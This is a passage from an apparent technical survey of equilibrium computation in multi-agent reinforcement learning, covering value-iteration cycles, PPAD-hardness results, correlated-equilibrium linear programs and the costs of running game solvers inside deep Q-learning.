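The cycle has no ties, so the joint-action values at each step determine which action to take, and neither player needs to randomise. The player with the turn always expects more than the 4 it would get in the stationary equilibrium.

To extract a cycle, the algorithm runs value iteration for many sweeps and looks for an earlier set of state values that nearly matches the last one. If the match is k sweeps back, the last k policies form the cycle. The players follow these policies in reverse order, because each sweep uses the previous sweep's values as the values of the next states. If the two sets of values differ by at most ε, no player can gain more than εγ/(1 − γ^k) by deviating. For the five-step cycle above, this bound is slightly less than ε.

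Because the values are bounded, two sets must eventually be close, so a long enough search always succeeds. For general games, how long the search takes and how long the cycle will be are open questions. For NoSDE games, Zinkevich and colleagues proved that value iteration with the utilitarian rule finds a cyclic equilibrium after finitely many sweeps.

The cycles can be very long. Zinkevich and colleagues studied another two-player game, in which the player with the turn can end the game or pass. If player A ends it, A gets 1 and B gets −2. If B ends it, A gets 2 and B gets −1. Both prefer B to end the game, but B would like to put off the loss. The reported cycle has 4 policies at a discount factor of 2/3, 8 at 0.9 and 693,149 at 0.999999. In all but three of the policies in the longest cycle, both players pass.

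### Random games

NoSDE games are designed to be difficult for value iteration, so they can't be used to estimate how often it fails in other games. Zinkevich and colleagues therefore tested it on randomly generated games with whole-number rewards from 0 to 99, random deterministic transitions and a discount factor of 3/4. They ran 1,000 sweeps and checked whether the values had converged or entered a cycle of up to 100 policies.

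The first set consisted of turn-taking games with 2 to 5 states and 2 to 10 actions, with 1,000 games for each combination. Value iteration converged to a cycle in 99.99% of them, counting a stationary policy as a cycle of length one. Of the games in which it did not reach a stationary equilibrium, 48% had no deterministic stationary equilibrium. The rest had one that value iteration did not find, so the method can fail even in games that do not require randomising.

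In the second set, both players moved at once, and the eight methods compared were friend, foe, a utilitarian Nash rule and five correlated-equilibrium rules. In 26% of the largest games, which had ten states and three actions per player, none of the eight reached a stationary equilibrium. The utilitarian correlated rule alone found a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time.

The 26% comes from only 100 games, so the true rate could easily be several percentage points higher or lower. The more informative result is that failures became more common as the number of states increased. The researchers think this is because a larger game is more likely to contain some group of states where the values cycle. Most applications have far more than ten states, but their rewards and transitions aren't random, so failures may be more or less common in them. Greenwald and colleagues also found cycles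 outside random games, in Hu and Wellman's first grid game and in a model of automated sellers setting prices.

### Fixed horizons

The impossibility result holds only if the policy must be stationary. If the game lasts for a fixed number of steps, solving the stage games backwards from the end gives a Nash equilibrium of the whole game. Kearns, Mansour and Singh proved this in *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games* (2000) for any starting state and any rule for choosing among the stage games' equilibria.

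The proof works backwards from the last step, like the fixed-length versions of Nash-Q. At each step, play at later steps is already settled, so the joint-action values are correct and any equilibrium of the stage game can be used. The choice made at a tie changes the values at earlier steps, but it doesn't have to reproduce the values it was based on, as it would in a stationary equilibrium, where the same policy applies at every step.

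In the keep-or-send game, the backward calculation uses the same sweeps as value iteration from zero. With one step left, both players keep. With two left, player 1 sends and player 2 keeps, and with three left, both send. Each of these policies is correct for its number of remaining steps. The failure comes from playing the last sweep's policy forever.

Kearns and colleagues had announced a counterexample for infinite games in the same paper. In that game, value iteration produces policies that are not close to a Nash equilibrium at infinitely many sweeps, and no fixed rule for selecting equilibria prevents this. The 2005 theorem added an explanation by showing that joint-action values can be insufficient to determine an equilibrium.

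Fixed horizons also help in games that never end, because discounting makes the distant future almost irrelevant. Jin and colleagues' algorithm for turn-taking games solves the game backwards over a long enough horizon, after which the players may do anything. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 3/4, 24 steps are enough to ensure that no player can gain more than 0.01 by deviating. The algorithm is fast, whereas finding a stationary equilibrium of the same games is PPAD-hard, as Jin and colleagues and *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) independently proved.

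A policy that varies with time may be acceptable, depending on its use. Someone who controls all the players and wants to compute an equilibrium can easily add a step counter. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) concludes that relaxing Nash equilibrium to correlated equilibrium makes one-shot games easier to solve, but that in general-sum Markov games with many states the designer must also give up stationarity. The learning algorithms with the strongest guarantees in these games, including V-learning, do so.

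Independent players would find a time-dependent policy harder to use, because they must agree on the time and on the horizon. In the keep-or-send game, player 1 keeps at the first step if the policy is calculated over 24 steps, but sends if it is calculated over 23. Either horizon leads to a near-equilibrium if both players use it, but if one used 24 and the other 23, they would be one step out of phase in the same cycle. The players therefore still have an equilibrium-selection problem, because they must agree on where to start in the cycle. A time-dependent policy also takes more memory, since the players must store a separate policy for each step or for each position in a cycle.

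### Learners that remember more than values

The theorem applies only to learners that derive their policy from joint-action values alone, so another way around it is to use a learner that also remembers past values. *Combining No-regret and Q-learning* (Kash, Sullins and Hofmann, 2020) tested such a method, local no-regret learning, on the same keep-or-send game. The algorithm puts a separate no-regret learner in each state. A no-regret learner adjusts its action probabilities so that, over time, its average reward is at least as good as that of the best single action in hindsight. Here the "rewards" are the current action values, calculated from the other player's current policy. The memory of past values lets the learner arrive at particular probabilities even when the current values are tied.

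Kash and colleagues tried six no-regret rules, and with all six, the joint-action values averaged over the run converged to the correct equilibrium values. The average policies also converged, but only two of the six reached the stationary equilibrium, in which player 1 sends with probability 2/3. The other four converged to the wrong policy even though their average values were correct, which is consistent with the theorem.

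The two successful rules were optimistic multiplicative weights, which gives extra weight to the most recent values, and regret matching++, a new rule that counts only the occasions when an action would have done better than the current policy. With these rules, both the current policy and the average policy converged, while under the other four the current policy kept cycling. Optimistic multiplicative weights had to count the latest value at least three times to converge, more than its theory for simpler games requires. Both rules also converged when the algorithm updated only the states it visited during play.

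Kash and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration of convergence to the stationary equilibrium in this game. They proved convergence for single-agent problems and some limited extensions, but not for Markov games, so convergence in one NoSDE game doesn't guarantee it in others. Training is also centralised, because each learner needs the other's current action probabilities. Neither Nash-Q nor correlated-Q requires this.

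## How hard it is to compute the equilibria

Rules like Nash-Q and correlated-Q have to solve a stage game at every update, and the solutions must together form an equilibrium of the whole Markov game. For Nash equilibrium, both problems are computationally hard. For correlated equilibrium, solving a stage game is easy as long as the payoff table is small, but finding an equilibrium of the whole game is hard even when every stage game is trivial.

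"Hard" here refers to how the running time grows with the size of the input. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows polynomially, for example as the square or cube of the input size. Doubling the input makes a cubic algorithm eight times slower, whereas one extra bit is enough to double the time of an algorithm that takes 2^n steps on an input of n bits.

### What PPAD-completeness means

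NP-completeness, the usual sign of a hard problem, applies to problems that ask whether a solution exists. A Nash equilibrium always exists, so the problem of computing one belongs to the class PPAD instead. *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) describes PPAD as one of the best-known classes of problems that always have a solution and whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time.

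The standard PPAD problem is End-of-Line. It involves a finite network of points joined by arrows, in which each point has at most one arrow in and at most one arrow out. One known point has an arrow out but none in, so it starts a path. The path cannot loop back on itself, so it must end somewhere, and the task is to find that end or the end of any other path. Following the arrows always works, but it can take a very long time. The network is given as two small programs that compute the next and previous point, and n bits are enough to label 2^n points. With n = 100, the path could have more than 10^30 steps.

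The Lemke-Howson algorithm follows a path of this kind, and such paths put two-player Nash equilibrium in PPAD. PPAD-completeness also requires a way to turn any End-of-Line problem into a game whose equilibria give an end of a path. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou found one for games with several players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then did so for two players. A fast algorithm for two-player Nash equilibrium would therefore solve every problem in PPAD quickly, which is evidence, though not a proof, that no such algorithm exists. Cryptographers have added to this evidence by showing that PPAD contains hard problems if certain assumptions behind modern encryption are true.

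### Approximate Nash equilibria

A learner's Q-values are only estimates, so the learner may not need an exact equilibrium. With three or more players, the exact probabilities can be irrational, so a computer can't write them out in full. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating, with all payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Chen, Deng and Teng proved that finding one in a two-player game is still PPAD-complete if ε has to shrink as the game grows, for example as 1/N for N actions per player.

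A fixed ε makes the problem easier. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that some approximate equilibrium uses few actions. Their argument starts from an exact equilibrium, draws roughly (log N)/ε² actions at random from each player's strategy, and has each player choose evenly among its own draws. That many draws represent the original strategies well enough that no deviation gains more than ε. An algorithm can therefore find an approximate equilibrium by trying every collection of that many actions, in time of about N^((log N)/ε²). This quasipolynomial time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The method doesn't help with a typical stage game, because with 16 actions and ε = 0.1 the exponent is in the hundreds.

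In *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, Rubinstein (2016) proved that for some constant ε essentially no faster algorithm exists, assuming that End-of-Line takes nearly exponential time (PPAD-ETH). In *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, Golowich (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to show that the 1/ε² in the exponent is also nearly unavoidable as ε shrinks.

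Polynomial-time algorithms exist only for much larger errors. The best guarantee for two players was 1/3 until October 2026, when *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) reduced it to about 0.3095. This error is still too large to be useful in Chicken. Payoffs in that game run from 0 to 7, so an error of 0.3095 on payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1 lets a driver gain up to 2.17 by deviating. If both drivers stay on course and crash, each could gain only 2 by swerving. A certain crash therefore counts as an approximate equilibrium, although it gives each driver 0 and every exact equilibrium gives each at least 2.

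The guarantees weaken with more players. The guaranteed error rises to about 0.5 for three players and 0.67 for four, and an error of 1 allows any behaviour. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, showed that this decline is probably unavoidable. For every ε below 1, there is some fixed number of players for which finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes at least nearly quasipolynomial time, again assuming PPAD-ETH.

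Two other results from October 2026 affect the assumptions behind these theorems. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the original Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. It concerned 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas. Deng and colleagues explain that the new 3-SAT algorithms do not contradict PPAD-ETH, because they save only small factors in the exponent, which PPAD-ETH already allows.

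The other result, a proof of the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, strengthens the case for hardness. It appears in *OpenAI Math* (2026), a catalogue of theorems by an internal OpenAI model. According to the conjecture, certain circuit problems in PPAD remain hard even if a solution may violate a small fixed fraction of the constraints. Golowich had to assume both the conjecture and PPAD-ETH, but now only PPAD-ETH is still an assumption. The new theorem also removes a condition from the hardness results for Markov games.

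### Linear programs and the size of the table

Linear programming can solve two-player zero-sum games in polynomial time. The restriction to two players matters, because we can turn any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a player who has no choices and receives minus the sum of the others' payoffs. Three-player zero-sum games are therefore at least as hard to solve as two-player general-sum games.

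Linear programs also find correlated equilibria in general-sum games with any number of players. They don't work for Nash equilibria in these games because the players randomise independently, so the probability of a joint action is a product of unknowns and the equilibrium conditions are not linear. In a correlated equilibrium, the probability of each joint action is a separate unknown, which makes the conditions linear but results in many more unknowns. With 4 agents and 16 actions each, a Nash equilibrium consists of 64 probabilities and a correlated equilibrium of 65,536.

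With n agents and A actions each, the payoff table has A^n entries per agent. The linear program for a correlated equilibrium has A^n variables and nA(A − 1) incentive constraints, one for each combination of agent, recommended action and alternative action.

| Agents | Actions each | Variables | Payoffs in the table | Incentive constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 256 | 512 | 480 |
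| 3 | 6 | 216 | 648 | 90 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 262,144 | 960 |
| 6 | 6 | 46,656 | 279,936 | 180 |
| 8 | 16 | 4,294,967,296 | 34,359,738,368 | 1,920 |

Going from 4 to 8 agents doubles the number of constraints but squares the number of variables. The program is still polynomial in the size of the table, but the table is exponential in the number of agents. At four bytes per payoff, the table for a single state with 8 agents takes up about 137 gigabytes.

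The constraints are also long, because each one includes a variable for every joint action that contains the recommended action. With 4 agents and 16 actions each, that is 4,096 variables per constraint, so the 960 constraints together have about 3.9 million coefficients. Coarse correlated equilibrium needs only nA = 64 constraints, but still has all 65,536 variables.

A linear program with 960 inequalities and one equation has an optimal solution with at most 961 non-zero variables. A mediator could therefore choose among at most 961 of the 65,536 joint actions, but finding out which ones is difficult.

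Some games can be described compactly, without the full table. In a polymatrix game, each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate two-player games with each of the others. With 8 agents and 16 actions each, such a game takes 14,336 numbers to describe. Nash equilibria can still be hard to compute. Deng and colleagues cite a proof that closely approximating one is PPAD-hard even if each player has two actions and interacts with only three others. Correlated equilibria are easier. In 2008, Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden gave an algorithm that finds one in polynomial time for many kinds of compact game. But they showed that finding the best one, as correlated-Q's utilitarian rule requires, is often NP-hard. Even if a Markov game's rewards split into pairs, its joint-action values may not, because the next state can depend on everyone's actions at once.

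*Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) gives a hardness result for correlated equilibria in games where players choose points from a region bounded by linear constraints. The result does not affect the linear program for a finite payoff table.

### The whole Markov game

In a turn-taking game, only one player acts in each state, so solving a stage game means picking that player's highest-valued action. Yet *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* proved that finding an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-hard, even with two players, a discount factor of 1/2 and an allowed error that does not shrink as the game grows. All the difficulty comes from making the policies in different states consistent.

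Relaxing Nash equilibrium to coarse correlated equilibrium does not make the computation easier when only one player's action counts in each state. The players then have nothing to correlate within a state, so a correlated policy has the same effect as independent ones.

The proof builds on the effect in the keep-or-send game, where player 1's indifference in one state fixes player 2's probabilities in the other. It connects many states this way so that their probabilities behave like the values in a circuit of logic gates. Because the circuit may contain cycles, we cannot evaluate the gates in order. For example, if a NOT gate feeds its output back into its own input, neither 0 nor 1 is consistent, but 1/2 is. A consistent set of values always exists, but finding one is as hard as End-of-Line.

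The theorem has two versions, one for each of two kinds of equilibrium. In the stricter kind, no player can gain much by deviating, whatever the starting state, and this hardness result never depended on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. In the weaker kind, no player can gain much on average over a given distribution of starting states. Hardness at a fixed error did depend on the conjecture for this kind, so the October 2026 proof of the conjecture makes that result unconditional too.

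Results for turn-taking games left open whether coarse correlated equilibria are hard to find only when they are effectively Nash equilibria. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) answered this in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* by studying games in which both players affect the rewards but only one, the controller, affects the next state. They proved that finding an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is also PPAD-complete in these games, with two actions per player and any fixed discount factor of at least 1/16.

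In their construction, the second player earns 1 for matching the controller's action. In the version for the stricter equilibrium, the controller's immediate reward depends only on the second player's action, so the controller's own action affects its total reward only through the next state. The transitions then make the controller prefer whatever action the logic gate requires, and the second player matches it.

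Their example shows that a policy can be an equilibrium only because the players' actions are correlated. In one state, both players choose action 0 with probability 4/5 and both choose action 1 with probability 1/5, so they always match. If they randomised separately with the same probabilities, they would match only 68% of the time. This would not be an equilibrium, because the second player could match 80% of the time by always choosing 0.

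The hardness result for the weaker kind of equilibrium also relied on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, in a version for a problem called Pure-Circuit. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) cites a proof that this version is equivalent to the original conjecture, so the October theorem covers it.

Two related problems are easy. If the controller affects only the transitions and the other players affect only the rewards, the others can solve each stage game separately, and the controller then faces an ordinary Markov decision process. In any single-controller game, no-regret learning efficiently finds a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the mediator makes one random draw at the start and gives each player a stationary policy to follow. The problem becomes hard when the mediator must make a new draw at every step, using a rule that depends only on the current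 state.

### What this means for learning rules

Correlated-Q's linear program can be solved in polynomial time for two players, so each sweep of value iteration is fast. If a sweep changes no value by more than δ, the policy the solver just returned is an approximate equilibrium of the whole game, in which no player can gain more than 2δ/(1 − γ) by deviating. If polynomially many sweeps were always enough to make δ small, value iteration would therefore solve a PPAD-hard problem in polynomial time.

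The same argument shows why nobody has found a non-expansion that works for general-sum games. Suppose some quickly computable f returned equilibrium payoffs and was a non-expansion. With rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 1/2 and a starting table of zeros, the sweep after the tenth would change no entry by more than 0.001, so no player could gain more than 0.004 by deviating. Every problem in PPAD could then be solved quickly. Farina and colleagues make a related point about single-controller games. They had hoped to find equilibria through a contraction, but that would make every PPAD problem also solvable by local search, which complexity theorists consider unlikely.

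Unlike Zinkevich and colleagues' theorem, the hardness results cover rules that remember past values, store extra information or make random choices. They also apply to learning from experience, because a computer that knows the rewards and transition probabilities can simulate the whole training run. D'Andrea and Light (2026), in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that we should not generally expect standard decentralised learning algorithms to converge to stationary equilibria.

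These results do not exclude a rule that always converges but is sometimes extremely slow. They also do not apply to policies that change over time. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* gives an algorithm that learns a time-dependent coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, from a number of samples that grows only linearly with the number of agents. V-learning's policies may also depend on the history of play. Garrido-Merchán notes that the experience V-learning needs scales with the largest number of actions any one agent has, not with the number of joint actions. With 4 agents and 16 actions each, the largest number for any one agent is 16, while there are 65,536 joint actions.

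Two-player zero-sum games are much easier to solve, even with stationary policies. If the discount factor is fixed, Shapley's sweeps approximate the values quickly. For turn-taking games, Thomas Dueholm Hansen, Peter Bro Miltersen and Uri Zwick proved that strategy iteration finds an exact solution in polynomial time (cited in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, 2026). Sweeping is slow when the discount factor is close to 1. At 0.999999, reducing the error tenfold takes about 2.3 million sweeps. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026) gives a faster way to find the fixed point of such a sweep and applies it to turn-taking zero-sum games.

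### Worst cases and ordinary games

PPAD-hardness is a worst-case result. No efficient algorithm is likely to work on every game, but games that imitate logic circuits may be rare in practice. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programs can take exponentially many steps on specially built problems but is usually fast on real ones.

Smoothed analysis explains this by adding a little random noise to the input and measuring the average running time. If the hard cases are isolated, the noise removes them. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) shows that this approach works for some turn-based zero-sum games.

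Adding small random noise to a game's payoffs is unlikely to make Nash equilibria easy to compute. An exact equilibrium of a slightly perturbed game is an approximate equilibrium of the original, and approximate equilibria are also hard to find. Chen, Deng and Teng used this to show that two-player games have no algorithm with polynomial smoothed running time, unless randomised algorithms can solve every PPAD problem efficiently. The same reasoning gives a stronger result for stationary equilibria of Markov games. Approximating these equilibria to within a fixed error is PPAD-hard, so even noise that stays the same size as the game grows cannot make the problem easy, as long as the noise is small enough. The sampling noise in a learner's Q-tables is therefore unlikely to remove the hard cases.

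Correlated-Q converged in Greenwald and Hall's grid games, which gives the objection some support. However, repeated solving often failed to reach a stationary equilibrium in Zinkevich and colleagues' random games, which were not designed to be difficult. A computer could search such small games by brute force, so these failures are not direct evidence of computational hardness.

The objection is stronger for single stage games. PPAD-completeness describes how worst-case difficulty grows with the size of the game, and standard solvers easily handle a two-player game with a handful of actions. By contrast, every game without special structure needs a full payoff table, which for 8 agents with 16 actions each has 34 billion payoffs per state.

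Having many agents can also help, if each has little influence. D'Andrea and Light study games in which the next state depends on a weighted total of everyone's actions, as when drivers choose routes through a road network or people draw on a shared resource. If there are n players with equal weight, each one's effect on the next state shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Two standard kinds of learning algorithm then reach an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium, with an error that shrinks at the same rate. In one of them, a policy-gradient method, each player needs to observe only the state and its own actions and rewards, so the method never has to build a joint payoff table.

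## What changes when a neural network replaces the table

Training a neural network adds practical difficulties to the computational ones. Minimax-Q could store every state's value and re-solve only the game it had just changed. With a network, each gradient step changes many games at once, so stored solutions go out of date. *Turbocharging Solution Concepts* (Marris, Gemp and colleagues, 2022) points out that Nash-Q and correlated-Q must recompute the policy whenever the values change, and also every time the agents act if there are too many states to store.

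The argument that this makes equilibrium solving impractical in deep reinforcement learning has five premises:

1. The network must output a payoff for every joint action.
2. Every sampled transition needs its own solve.
3. Value estimates are noisy, and a small error can switch the chosen equilibrium and hence the target.
4. Standard solvers run poorly in batches on graphics processors and are awkward to differentiate through.
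5. The method needs every agent's rewards and a fully observed state.

### A payoff for every joint action

The last layer of a DQN has one output per action. The shared update requires one output per agent for every joint action, which is 262,144 outputs for 4 agents with 16 actions each. If the layer before has 128 units, the output layer has 33.6 million weights, compared with 2,048 for a single agent with 16 actions. The network could instead take a joint action as input and output only that action's values, but the solver needs the whole payoff table, so the program would have to evaluate the network on 65,536 joint actions for every game it solves.

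The size of the table also affects what the network can learn. Each transition provides evidence about one joint action, and the network has to estimate the payoffs of the rest by generalising. The solver uses these estimates like any other payoff, so a wrong value for an untried joint action can determine the equilibrium.

In practice, large games remain out of reach mainly because no program can build their payoff tables explicitly, according to *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (2025). Marris and colleagues met the same limit when they trained a network to solve games, even though they found a compact way to write the answer. For 4 agents with 16 actions each, their network needs only 64 numbers to describe a coarse correlated equilibrium and 1,024 for a correlated one. Recovering the probabilities of all 65,536 joint actions from those numbers still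 requires the full payoff table.

The problem does not arise in small games. Two agents with 18 actions each have only 324 joint actions, and a zero-sum game needs only one payoff per joint action. A designer can also assume that the agents interact in pairs, although this is usually only an approximation. Four agents form six pairs, so with 16 actions each and zero-sum payoffs within every pair, the network needs 1,536 outputs.

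### One solve per sampled transition

To compute its targets, the learner has to solve the game at the next state of each transition in the batch. With batches of 32 and 10 million updates, that makes 320 million games. Solving them one after another, at one millisecond each, takes about 89 hours. Choosing actions adds another solve for every step of play.

The count matches how published algorithms work. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2022) introduced Nash-DQN, a deep version of Nash-Q for two-player zero-sum games. It solves a game for each transition in the batch, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the algorithm this way.

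The time per solve varies much more. Ding and colleagues timed several software packages on 1,000 random zero-sum games with six actions per player, using a laptop without a graphics processor. Marris and colleagues timed an iterative solver that looks for the highest-entropy correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium, a harder problem than solving a linear program. The last column shows how long 320 million solves would take one after another.

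| Solver | Time per game | 320 million games |
|---|---|---|
| **Assumed above** | 1 ms | 89 hours |
| **ECOS** | 1.5 ms | 5.6 days |
| **CVXPY** | 9 ms | 33 days |
| **PuLP** | 20 ms | 74 days |
| **Iterative solver for highest entropy** | 50 ms | 185 days |
| **Nashpy, finding all Nash equilibria** | 751 ms | 7.6 years |

The last row shows that, even in games this small, a learner could not list every Nash equilibrium at each update before choosing one.

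Nash-DQN's video-game experiments used more solves than the example. Ding and colleagues trained for 50,000 episodes of up to 300 steps, with batches of 128. At one batch per step, that is up to 1.92 billion solves, which would take 33 days if run one after another at 1.5 milliseconds each. Ding and colleagues completed repeated runs on six games, using a server with 192 processor cores and eight graphics processors. They report that the solver took a "considerable portion" of the computing time but don't say how much.

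The 89-hour estimate assumes that the games are solved one after another. The games in a batch are independent, so 192 cores could ideally do the same work in 28 minutes. A target network's parameters also stay fixed between copies, so the learner can solve the game at a stored next state once and reuse the solution until the next copy. Nash-DQN copies its network every 1,000 updates and draws from a buffer of 100,000 transitions. Between copies it makes 128,000 draws, but only about 72,000 different transitions come up, so storing the solutions would avoid about 44% of the solves.

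Larger batches help even more. The network that Marris and colleagues trained solves 4,096 games in 2.5 milliseconds. At that rate, 320 million solves would take a little over three minutes, assuming the games arrive 4,096 at a time. If every update has to wait for its own 32 games and each call still takes 2.5 milliseconds, 10 million updates take about seven hours. A target network also helps here, because the learner can draw the transitions for many updates in advance and solve all their games in one call. How much the solves slow training therefore depends on the solver and the hardware.

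### Errors in the values

In a two-player zero-sum game, noise in the joint-action values can shift a target by no more than the largest error in those values, because the value of the game is a non-expansion. Small solver errors can still build up over a long game. If every solve returns a value that is wrong by up to ε, the joint-action values can settle as much as γε/(1 − γ) away from the correct ones, which is 99ε when γ = 0.99. This may explain why Ding and colleagues found solver accuracy critical, especially in video games with long horizons, although they report no measurements of this effect.

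General-sum games have no such protection. In the earlier Nash-Q example, player 1's value drops from 2 to 1 at a tie. With a table, this problem can disappear as the learning rate falls, unless the true values are tied. Networks usually keep learning at a rate that does not shrink to zero, and each update for one state also changes the estimates for others, so estimates near a tie can cross it repeatedly.

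Suppose the two equilibria in that example have true total payoffs of 3 and 3.1, and the solver picks the higher total. If each of the four payoffs has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between the totals has a standard deviation of 0.2. The solver then picks the wrong equilibrium 31% of the time. With γ = 0.9, each switch between equilibria moves player 1's target by 0.9, nine times the typical error in a payoff.

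A stricter selection rule removes one source of instability. *Reinforcement Nash Equilibrium Solver* (2024) points out that when a network is trained on solved games, a game with several equilibria has several possible labels. Marris and colleagues therefore prefer objectives with a unique solution, such as maximum entropy. But even a unique solution can jump after a small change in payoffs. In the earlier game where only player 1 has a real choice, T gives payoffs (x, 1) and B gives (0, 0), so player 2's value jumps from 0 to 1 as x rises past zero.

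Allowing approximate equilibria smooths out this jump. Suppose player 1 can give up at most 0.1 in expected payoff and chooses the highest-entropy policy within that limit. When x is between −0.2 and 0.2, player 1 plays T half the time. Above 0.2, it plays T with probability 1 − 0.1/x, and below −0.2 with probability 0.1/|x|. Player 2's value now rises gradually, from 0.1 at x = −1 to 0.9 at x = 1.

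Marris and colleagues' method lets the user set such a tolerance. The tolerance does not restore the convergence proof, because near x = 0.2 player 2's value still changes 2.5 times as fast as x. With a tolerance of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the value changes up to 25 times as fast as x. A designer therefore has to give up some accuracy to gain stability.

The theory shows that small errors can cause large changes in the target, but it doesn't show how often this happens in deep learning. Xie, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation*, trained an attacker and a defender in a simulated computer network. They computed the value targets from the agents' current policies and used equilibria only to train those policies, because they expected equilibrium targets to be "highly volatile early in training". They did not train a version with equilibrium targets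 for comparison.

Their reasoning also fits their own setting poorly. The game is two-player and zero-sum, so a small change in a stage game's payoffs cannot make its equilibrium value jump, but it can make the equilibrium strategy jump. If two actions have payoffs of 0.01 and 0 whatever the opponent does, an error of −0.02 in the first payoff makes the solver switch completely from the first action to the second, although the value of the game changes by only 0.01. In Nash Q-Network, the policies learn from these equilibrium strategies, so they remain exposed to sudden changes even though the value targets do not use the strategies.

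### Solvers on graphics processors

A graphics processor (GPU) is fast when it applies the same operation to many numbers at once, but each step of the simplex method or Lemke-Howson depends on the result of the one before. Some games also need more steps than others, so a batch takes as long as its slowest game. Conventional solvers therefore usually run on ordinary processors (CPUs). Lu, Peng and Yang (2024) note in *MPAX* that moving problems from the GPU to the CPU and back adds delay, prevents batching and interrupts the calculation of derivatives.

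Rewriting such a solver for a GPU is possible but awkward. *linrax* (Gould, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2025) adapts the simplex method to JAX, a Python library that compiles programs for GPUs. JAX requires the size of every array to be fixed before the program runs. A simplex program normally deletes redundant constraints, which would make array sizes depend on the data. *linrax* instead leaves the surplus variables in place and changes the rule for choosing which variable to remove at each step. It can compute derivatives only in forward mode, which takes more computation as the number of inputs grows and so would be poorly suited to a network with millions of parameters.

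These problems affect particular algorithms and do not rule out batch solving. Lu and colleagues use a first-order method, which improves an approximate solution through repeated matrix-vector multiplication and simple adjustments. Their solver can handle many linear programs at once if they all have the same shape, as those for stage games do when the agents' action sets stay the same. Blin, Gualandi and colleagues (2026), in *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP*, combine the multiplications for a whole batch into larger matrix operations, which GPUs handle efficiently. They find that the method outperforms simplex solvers at some problem sizes, depending on the hardware. But batching linear programs does not help find Nash equilibria of general-sum games.

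Batch methods have their own reliability problems. Gould and colleagues warn that first-order solvers may fail to converge when some constraints duplicate others, as happens in a stage game if two actions always give the same payoffs. Ding and colleagues tested multiplicative weights, a simple iterative method that can process a whole batch in parallel. With large batches and few iterations, it was faster but less accurate than ECOS, and they kept ECOS.

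Iterative methods can also struggle with general-sum games that have only a few actions. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Right Solver at the Right Time*, studied games with three to five actions per player and found that a method could make good progress at first and then stall or cycle. In one game with five actions per player, the extragradient method began to oscillate. Switching to fictitious play after 20 payoff evaluations reduced the average gap from equilibrium over the run by 69%. A controller they trained to make such switches did 12% to 15% better than choosing one method for each game in advance. *Is Nash Equilibrium Approximator Learnable?* (2021) reports that in much larger games, with 300 actions per player, three standard iterative methods took much longer than a trained network to reach the same accuracy, and sometimes never reached it.

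Even rare failures matter when training requires millions of solves. In Marris and colleagues' tests, the ECOS solver succeeded on 98% of games with 16 actions per player and on no games with 32 actions per player. At a 98% success rate, nearly half of all batches of 32 games would contain at least one failed solve, which the training program must handle.

The objection about derivatives is weaker, because the shared update doesn't need to differentiate through the solver. Like DQN, Nash-DQN treats the target as a fixed number and differentiates only the network's prediction for the joint action that the agents played, so the solver can be any program that returns the right value. Derivatives through the solver matter for other purposes, such as adjusting a game's payoffs to produce a desired equilibrium. Sun and colleagues had a similar problem when they wanted to train a good starting point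 for their controller, which switches abruptly between methods. They trained a second, smooth model to predict the controller's performance and differentiated that instead.

### Rewards and hidden information

Nash-Q requires each agent to observe every agent's reward. This is less of a restriction in deep learning, where a designer often trains all the agents in a simulator that can supply the rewards and the full state. The problem is harder when the agents won't see the full state during play.

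Suppose a coin lies under a cup. A player who cannot see it may guess heads, guess tails or pass. A correct guess earns 1, a wrong guess loses 2, and passing earns 0. A solver with access to the coin's state always recommends the correct guess and gives both states a value of 1. The player can't follow this advice, so the best choice is to pass, and the true value is 0. Training a policy network to imitate the solver doesn't help, because the player observes the same thing in both states and the network learns the average of the two recommendations. It never passes, and it guesses heads or tails with equal probability, losing 0.5 on average.

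Averaging the payoffs over the hidden states would solve the coin problem because the odds are fixed, but in many games the odds depend on another player's policy. In a card game, for example, player 1 might hold a strong hand half the time and always bet with it. If player 1 never bets with a weak hand, a bet means that the hand is strong. If player 1 always bets, half of the bets come from weak hands. The situation after the bet therefore has no self-contained stage game, because player 2's expected payoff from calling depends on what player 1 would have done with a different hand.

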